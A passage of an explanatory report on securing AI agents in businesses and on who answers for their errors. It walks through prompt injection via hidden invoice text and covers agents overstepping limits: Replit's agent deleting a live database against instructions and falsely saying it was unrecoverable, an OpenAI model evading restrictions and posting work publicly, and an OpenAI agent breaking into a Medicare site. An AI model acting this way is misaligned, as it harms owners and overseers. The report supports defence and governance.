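Developers have tried several ways to restore the separation between trusted instructions and untrusted text. They can train a model on simulated attacks so that it learns to follow only the trusted prompt, mark untrusted text with special symbols, or process untrusted text separately so that it can't affect the agent's main instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of this research, finds that training models to give trusted instructions more weight reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that researchers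 have tested this mainly on standalone models rather than working agents. Separate processing is effective, but it adds complexity and makes it harder for an agent to combine information from different sources. The survey concludes that the defences offer only partial protection. It also notes that the studies use different agents, attacks and measures of success, so a firm can't easily tell which defence is best.

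Attackers also adapt. *SecPO* lists several automated methods that repeatedly refine an attack against a particular defence, so a model that resists every attack known today may not resist later ones.

A deeper problem is that an agent should sometimes do what a document asks. *SecPO* excludes this case from its definition of the problem, along with cases where the agent has to judge whether to trust a text. Yet both are common in an office. An invoice may say "pay within 14 days" and "quote reference 7731", and the agent should do both. "Please note our new bank account" looks much the same and may well be genuine, but a model can't confirm that from the invoice alone, however well it reads. A careful clerk would phone the supplier on a number already on file.

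Small success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

A defence that stops 99% of attacks has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. This is the rule of three again, from the attacker's side. If the defence were ten times better, an attacker would need ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which may be easy if software writes the emails. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. A defence may block every version of the same trick, which lowers the attacker's chance of success,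 or the attacker may learn from each failure, which raises it.

It isn't clear how often prompt injection happens in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that security practitioners put it first in OWASP's 2026 list for the third year running, although it would not make the top ten if OWASP counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says firms work hard to block these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but there would also be few recorded incidents if victims failed to recognise the attacks, or if criminals still found older kinds of fraud easier.

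Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the same list. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says in the new list's announcement (OWASP, 2026) that expert judgement and recorded incidents agree most clearly on this risk. Whichever risk is greater, OWASP advises firms to assume that someone will eventually get a model to ignore its instructions, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

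### Private data, untrusted text and an outward channel

An agent is most exposed to data theft if it can read private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send information out of the firm. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. The mailbox is private, anyone can send a message to it, and the assistant's email tool can both read and send messages. A malicious email could therefore lead the assistant to search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

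This kind of theft requires all three parts, so a firm can prevent it by reliably removing any one of them. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. Without untrusted text, the attacker cannot reach the agent, and without an outward channel, the information stays inside the firm. In OWASP's example, the simplest solution is to give the assistant read-only access, because it never needed to send email.

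The invoice agent may have all three, because it sees the firm's prices, reads suppliers' documents and emails suppliers about short deliveries. The table shows what the accounts department could remove and what it would lose by doing so.

| What the firm removes | How | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Most private data | The agent sees only the records of the supplier whose invoice it is handling | It can't spot the same bill arriving under two suppliers' names |
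| Untrusted text | A separate program with no other access copies the order number, quantities and amount into fixed fields | The agent misses notes such as "two chairs to follow next week" |
| The outward channel | The agent drafts queries and a clerk sends them | The clerk spends time on every query |

For most firms, having a clerk send the replies to suppliers is probably the best choice. Queries are less common than invoices, and a supplier may prefer to hear from a person. But the clerk has to read the agent's drafts before sending them, because otherwise the agent can still use them to send information outside the firm.

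Removing the outward channel for messages doesn't protect the firm's money, because a fraudster can get a payment by misleading an agent that can pay, without seeing any private data. The fixed fields help, but a false amount from a forged invoice can still end up in the right field. The payment system should therefore compare the amount with the purchase order and delivery record, and pay only into the bank account already on file.

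### What happened at Replit and OpenAI

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but he reported that it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

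OpenAI disclosed its case in July 2026. It had given staff limited access to its long-running model, which then repeatedly did things they had not authorised. In the test where OpenAI told the model to use only Slack, the model got past restrictions on outside access and posted its work publicly on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI paused access to the model. (These events are different from the break-in at Hugging Face.)

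| | Replit | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access held | The application's live database | A restricted environment for long-running work, with permission to post to Slack |
| Boundary missing | A permission that protected live data | Restrictions that held, and monitoring of the whole job rather than single actions |
| Harm | The agent deleted live records | The model published work that OpenAI had meant to keep internal |
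| Repair | Lemkin restored the data, and Replit announced separate databases | OpenAI closed the submission, added tests, training and monitoring, and restored limited access |

Replit's agent could not have deleted the data without permission to do so, however it interpreted Lemkin's instruction. The data was recovered, which shows the value of being able to undo an agent's actions, and of testing whether this is possible rather than asking the agent.

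OpenAI's restriction was more than a written instruction, but it still failed. The company closed the public submission quickly, but other people had already used the method in their own work. This did them no harm, but a firm would be much worse off if its agent published its customer list.

OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because each may look acceptable while together they produce a result nobody would approve. For the invoice agent, creating a supplier, adding a bank account and drafting a payment are each ordinary, but if it does all three within a minute, somebody should phone the supplier. OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole sequence and can pause the work until a person has looked at it. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better on long jobs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing.

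The evidence that these repairs work is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. But in one of them, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had the power to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The low rating is not very reassuring given what the model attempted. OpenAI had also seen no serious evasion of its safeguards since restoring access, but it had restored access only several weeks earlier.

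### What OpenAI, OWASP and NIST offer

Firms can get different kinds of help with managing agents' access to their systems. They can buy a platform such as OpenAI's Frontier, follow OWASP's advice, or wait for NIST's guidelines.

| Source | What it provides | What it leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier | A platform on which, according to OpenAI, each agent has its own identity, explicit permissions and limits | Deciding what each agent needs, and checking that the limits hold |
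| OWASP | Causes, examples and remedies for excessive agency, and a new standard for controlling agents while they run | Building the controls and testing them |
| NIST | Questions about agents' identity and access, advice on existing standards, and a planned guide | Most decisions, until the guide appears |

OpenAI says in its announcement of Frontier that it has built in security and governance so that firms can use agents in "sensitive and regulated environments". The announcement doesn't explain how Frontier enforces limits on what agents can do, or report any independent test of those limits. A buyer should ask whether the connected systems block forbidden actions or the platform relies partly on the model not to attempt them.

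The connections that give Frontier's agents context also give a misled agent more private data to leak. A customer can use the platform to give an agent very wide or very narrow access, so the customer still has to work out how much access is safe.

OWASP gives more specific advice, much of it ordinary security practice that a firm can apply with software it already has. But OWASP doesn't inspect firms' systems, and following its list doesn't show that a control works. Some of the project's sponsors sell security products, though its main recommendations, giving agents fewer tools and permissions, don't require buying any.

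NIST has the most ambitious plan but has made the least progress on it. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposes building example systems from commercially available products and publishing a practical guide to them. The project would cover agents inside organisations and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

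In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, has published a summary of the comments but no practice guide. Firms already using agents will therefore have to make many of these decisions without one, though NIST thinks established identity and access standards are a good enough place to start.

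### What narrow access costs

Narrow access makes an agent less useful. Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 invoices a day. With narrow access it completes 70 and passes the other 30 to a clerk, who needs six minutes for each. If it could also read the department's notes on suppliers and change purchase orders, it would complete 90. The clerk would save two hours a day. At £30 an hour, that is worth £60 a day, or £15,000 over 250 working days.

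The firm can grant some of this access without granting all of it. Suppose 15 of the 20 extra invoices need only the notes, which explain customs such as the one for short deliveries, and the other five need a change to a purchase order.

| Extra access | Extra invoices completed each day | Clerk time saved in a year | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier notes | 15 | £11,250 | The agent reveals something in the notes |
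| Change purchase orders | 5 | £3,750 | The agent alters an order to match a false bill |

Letting the agent read the notes brings three-quarters of the benefit, and the firm can reduce the risk by having a clerk send the agent's emails. The power to change orders is worth much less, and it undermines the check of invoices against orders that protects every payment. If that power could lead to a £100,000 loss, it would be worth granting only if the chance of the loss were below 3.75% a year. The firm probably can't estimate such a small chance from its own records, so it would do better to keep the clerk.

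Access that is too narrow can also make a firm less safe. If an agent has to stop at every third invoice, someone who depends on it may lend it a login to get the work done. NIST warns that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure way is also the easy way, and the same is probably true of clerks with a month-end deadline. The firm should therefore make it quick to request more access and get an answer, even if it refuses many of the requests.

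## Who answers when an agent gets it wrong?

Suppose an accounts assistant with a month-end deadline lends the invoice agent a login. The assistant has told the agent to clear every overdue bill by five o'clock, and a request for wider access has gone unanswered for three days. A fraudster has sent one of the bills, a copy of a genuine £9,200 furniture invoice with hidden text giving a new bank account. The agent uses the borrowed login to change the supplier's bank details and drafts the payment. A clerk approves it along with 299 others that day. The money leaves on Friday, and the fraudster empties the account over the weekend.

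The furniture supplier still hasn't received its money, so the firm will normally have to pay the £9,200 again. The firm will probably never find the fraudster, but six other parties had some part in the payment.

### What each party controlled and could have known

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant who set the task | The instruction and the loan of the login | That the firm forbids sharing logins |
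| The clerk who approved the payment | Whether this payment went ahead | The supplier's name and the amount, but not the change of account, which the screen didn't show |
| The accounts manager who owns the agent | The agent's access and the clerk's workload | That access requests went unanswered and one clerk approved 300 drafts a day |
| The firm | Staffing, budgets and payment rules | That criminals often send false bank details |
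| The software supplier | The approval screen and the payment tool | That reviewers would rely on what the screen showed |
| The model developer | The model's training and the published warnings | That some hidden instructions would get through, but nothing about this invoice |

The clerk signed off on the payment and was the last person who could have stopped it, so the clerk is the easiest person to blame. But the clerk's screen didn't show the one fact that would have exposed the fraud. The accounts manager, who knew nothing about this invoice, knew a good deal about the conditions that let it through.

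There are three kinds of responsibility for the payment. The first is legal liability, which is about who must compensate whom. The firm owes the furniture supplier £9,200 even if all its staff behaved sensibly. The second is internal accountability, which is about who must explain the payment to the firm's directors and fix what allowed it. The accounts manager has to explain it even if it happened during the manager's holiday. The third is moral blame, which depends on what each person could have known and done. Most of it belongs to the fraudster, who will probably pay nothing.

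### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A firm might try to avoid liability by arguing that its software made the mistake. Air Canada argued something close to this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount.

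The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. For the claim to succeed, Air Canada must have owed Moffatt a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and done so negligently. Moffatt must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded interest, fees and C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted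 flights would have cost.

The same reasoning would make it hard for a firm to disown its invoice agent's emails. If the agent promised a supplier full payment for an incomplete delivery, and the supplier reasonably relied on the promise and lost money, the firm would struggle to avoid responsibility by arguing that software wrote the email.

But the ruling doesn't bind any court. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and relied on contract terms without producing a copy, so a firm with a clear contract might do better. The chatbot only gave information to a customer, so the decision offers little help with the £9,200 payment, where the agent acted in the firm's own systems and the firm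 itself lost the money.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has gone further and written a similar principle into statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers systems with varying autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs. It would almost certainly include the invoice agent.

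The statute removes one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The injured party still has to establish a claim, for example under the older rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*). Defendants also keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

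Suppose the agent mistakenly cancels a genuine payment to a Californian supplier. The supplier then misses payroll and sues the firm. The firm cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone, but it can still try to show that it took reasonable care, or that a fault in the vendor's software contributed to the loss.

The difficult cases will be about foreseeability. A firm that can't argue that the agent acted by itself may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which often amounts to the same defence. Courts will have to decide how far to accept it. The argument should get weaker as incidents accumulate. After the deletion at Replit, for instance, a firm would struggle to claim that it could not have imagined an agent damaging live records.

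### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act also imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. Its human oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of the human tendency to rely on them too much. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the systems, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and report serious incidents.

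The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not matching invoices. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They therefore don't yet bind anyone, and no court has decided how much authority or support is enough.

California's September 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone covers a narrower problem. Its effect will probably depend on how much a manager has to examine before a decision counts as the manager's own. A manager who signs a list of dismissals without reading it is in the same position as the clerk with the 300 drafts. Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI recommends that organisations keep people meaningfully accountable for their agents, but it is not legally binding.

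For an ordinary invoice agent, firms mostly have to rely on general rules about contracts and negligence, which leave them free to decide who inside the firm is accountable.

### A named owner with the power to stop the agent

The Vanson Bourne survey suggests that many firms have not decided who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations and public bodies to make a named executive accountable for the risks of their own use of AI. Professional Services Review, a small public body, has done something similar by naming its general manager as the accountable officer for AI in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement*.

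An executive can make sure that every agent has an owner, but can't be expected to know how the accounts department approves its payments. The invoice agent also needs an owner who does know, such as the accounts manager. That person should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, reduce its access, and hold back payments that staff haven't checked. Someone else needs the same powers when the manager is away, since a fraudster may well choose that time.

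A named owner who lacks the time, information or power to prevent mistakes is a scapegoat. Suppose the directors had named the clerk as responsible for the agent's payments. Checking 300 drafts at four minutes each would take 20 hours. The clerk can check only 105 in a seven-hour day, so a random selection would have a 65% chance of missing the forged invoice. Even if the clerk checked every draft, they might miss the fraud, because the screen doesn't show that the account has changed. And if the directors insist on paying every bill on time, the clerk can't hold back the 195 unchecked drafts.

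The accountability wedge lets people blame software that can't bear the consequences. Naming a powerless owner has the opposite fault, because that person bears the consequences of errors they couldn't prevent. This is unfair to the clerk and protects the firm poorly. If the directors only discipline the clerk, the next clerk gets the same screen and the same 300 drafts. Other staff will also learn to keep quiet about their mistakes, which gives a fraudster more time to empty the account.

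To judge an owner fairly, the directors should work out what the owner would have had to do to prevent the payment, and whether they had the time, information and power to do it. If not, the directors should look at whoever set those conditions. Here that is the accounts manager, who left the access request unanswered and gave one clerk too much to approve. But if the manager had warned the directors in writing that the workload was unsafe, and they had said to carry on, the directors should answer for the payment.

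Most people at work can point to a shortage of time, but overload is a good excuse only for those who reported it or had no chance to. It doesn't excuse a clerk who saw the new account number and approved the payment anyway, or an owner who knew about the overload for months and never mentioned it.

### Records that can settle the question

The directors can judge all this only if somebody kept the right records.

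| What the directors need to know | Record |
|---|---|
| Who allowed the agent to change bank details | Each grant of authority, with a name, a date, limits and an expiry date |
| What the agent had read | The original invoice file, including any hidden text |
| What the clerk saw before approving | A copy of the approval screen at that moment |
| What was running | The versions of the model, instructions and tools |
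| Who knew about the overload and the delayed request | Warnings and access requests, with the replies |

In this case, the directors would find no authorisation to change bank details, so they would look into the borrowed login rather than a bad decision by the manager. But the payment system would show the change under the login owner's name. The agent's own explanation can help the directors investigate, but it isn't enough to establish who was at fault.

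Records also matter in a dispute with an outsider. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada was in the best position to show what the discounted fare would have been, but it produced no evidence about it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

A firm may reasonably worry that detailed records will be used against it, since a saved warning that the manager ignored would help anyone suing the firm. But without records, the firm would find it hard to prove that it took reasonable care, or that its software supplier caused the loss.

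### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what can happen when only the organisation running an agent has the records. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme run by the government agency Services Australia.

The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, an Australian state, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI had not asked it to test the site's security. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that such tasks train models to find and interpret public information, and that the models are supposed to use published statistics. A health department could easily give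 an agent the same job. The setting was less typical, because OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products.

The agent had trouble finding the figures. A timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails tabled in parliament, shows that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare site's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

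| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review that followed the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
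| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

The agency heard about the break-in 83 days after it happened. OpenAI may not have known about it for the first 54 days, which would be a failure of monitoring. It knew for at least the last 29 days but failed to disclose it to the agency. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the agent's access was unauthorised and that the company should have handled its response better.

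Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had regarded the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

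The wish to gather facts is a less convincing excuse for the delay because the notice was still inaccurate. The September email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The agency had waited a month for a notice that was wrong about this, and the error matters because stolen credentials can give access to other systems. Kwon now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. That approach also requires the company to send corrections as it learns more.

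Services Australia shared some of the blame. Its site had a security flaw, the breach was "not super-sophisticated" according to Kwon, and OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials only heard about the incident nine days after the email. But Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written, so the agency depended on OpenAI's willingness to admit it.

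OpenAI set the task, ran the agent and developed the model, so no supplier or contract stood between the people who found the problem and the people who could report it. The news was still slow to get out. If a firm buys its agent from a company that uses another company's model, news of a problem may have to pass through both companies before it reaches the firm.

OpenAI is also paying to reconstruct events that it didn't monitor closely enough at the time. By October, it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had informed more than 100 organisations. It now monitors models in real time during tests. Kwon said this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

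### Whether Australia will require disclosure

OpenAI broke no clear duty to report the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, says that companies currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome a law requiring it. OpenAI had said earlier, about a different incident, that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting unintended AI behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

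In November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider" mandatory reporting, though headlines announced that reporting would be mandatory. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

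According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Australia's plans include a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government quickly. Officials are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. No one would have to prove that the harm was intended. As described, the offence targets developers, so it would not obviously cover a firm that only uses an invoice agent.

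Nobody has yet faced legal consequences for the Medicare incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no existing law, but this is less certain. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

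HeadTopics adds that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because a company that fears a fine has a strong reason to keep quiet about a breach that nobody else would discover. But the protection should not cover penalties for the harm itself, or a company could let its agents break into websites and avoid any penalty by reporting the break-ins promptly.

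### Supplier contracts and insurance

A firm can use its contracts to require prompt notice from suppliers without waiting for legislation. The contract can require the software supplier to report any incident affecting the firm to a named person within 48 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. It can also require notice before the supplier changes the model, and give the firm access to the logs it would need to investigate a wrong payment. The firm should ask for the same terms to apply to the model developer, with which it may have no contract of its own.

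The contract also affects how much of a loss the firm can recover. Suppose the £9,200 fraud costs another £1,800 to investigate, bringing the loss to £11,000. The firm pays £500 a month for the agent, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees. Even if the firm proves that the supplier broke the contract because the approval screen hid the change of account, it can recover at most £6,000. A small firm may not be able to negotiate a higher limit, but it can take the existing limit into account when setting the agent's payment ceiling.

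Insurance might cover part of the remaining £5,000. With an excess of £2,500, which the firm pays itself, the insurer would pay the other £2,500. But the policy may cover fraud by outsiders and not mistakes by software, or it may exclude payments that an employee approved. The £9,200 payment involved all three. If the firm told the insurer that staff phone every supplier to confirm a change of bank details, the insurer might also refuse the claim because the agent changed the details without anyone phoning. The firm should therefore describe the agent to its insurer before the first payment and ask it to say in writing whether the policy covers a payment like this one.

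Under either arrangement, the firm still has to pay the furniture supplier the £9,200 when it falls due, even if its claims against the software supplier and the insurer take another year.
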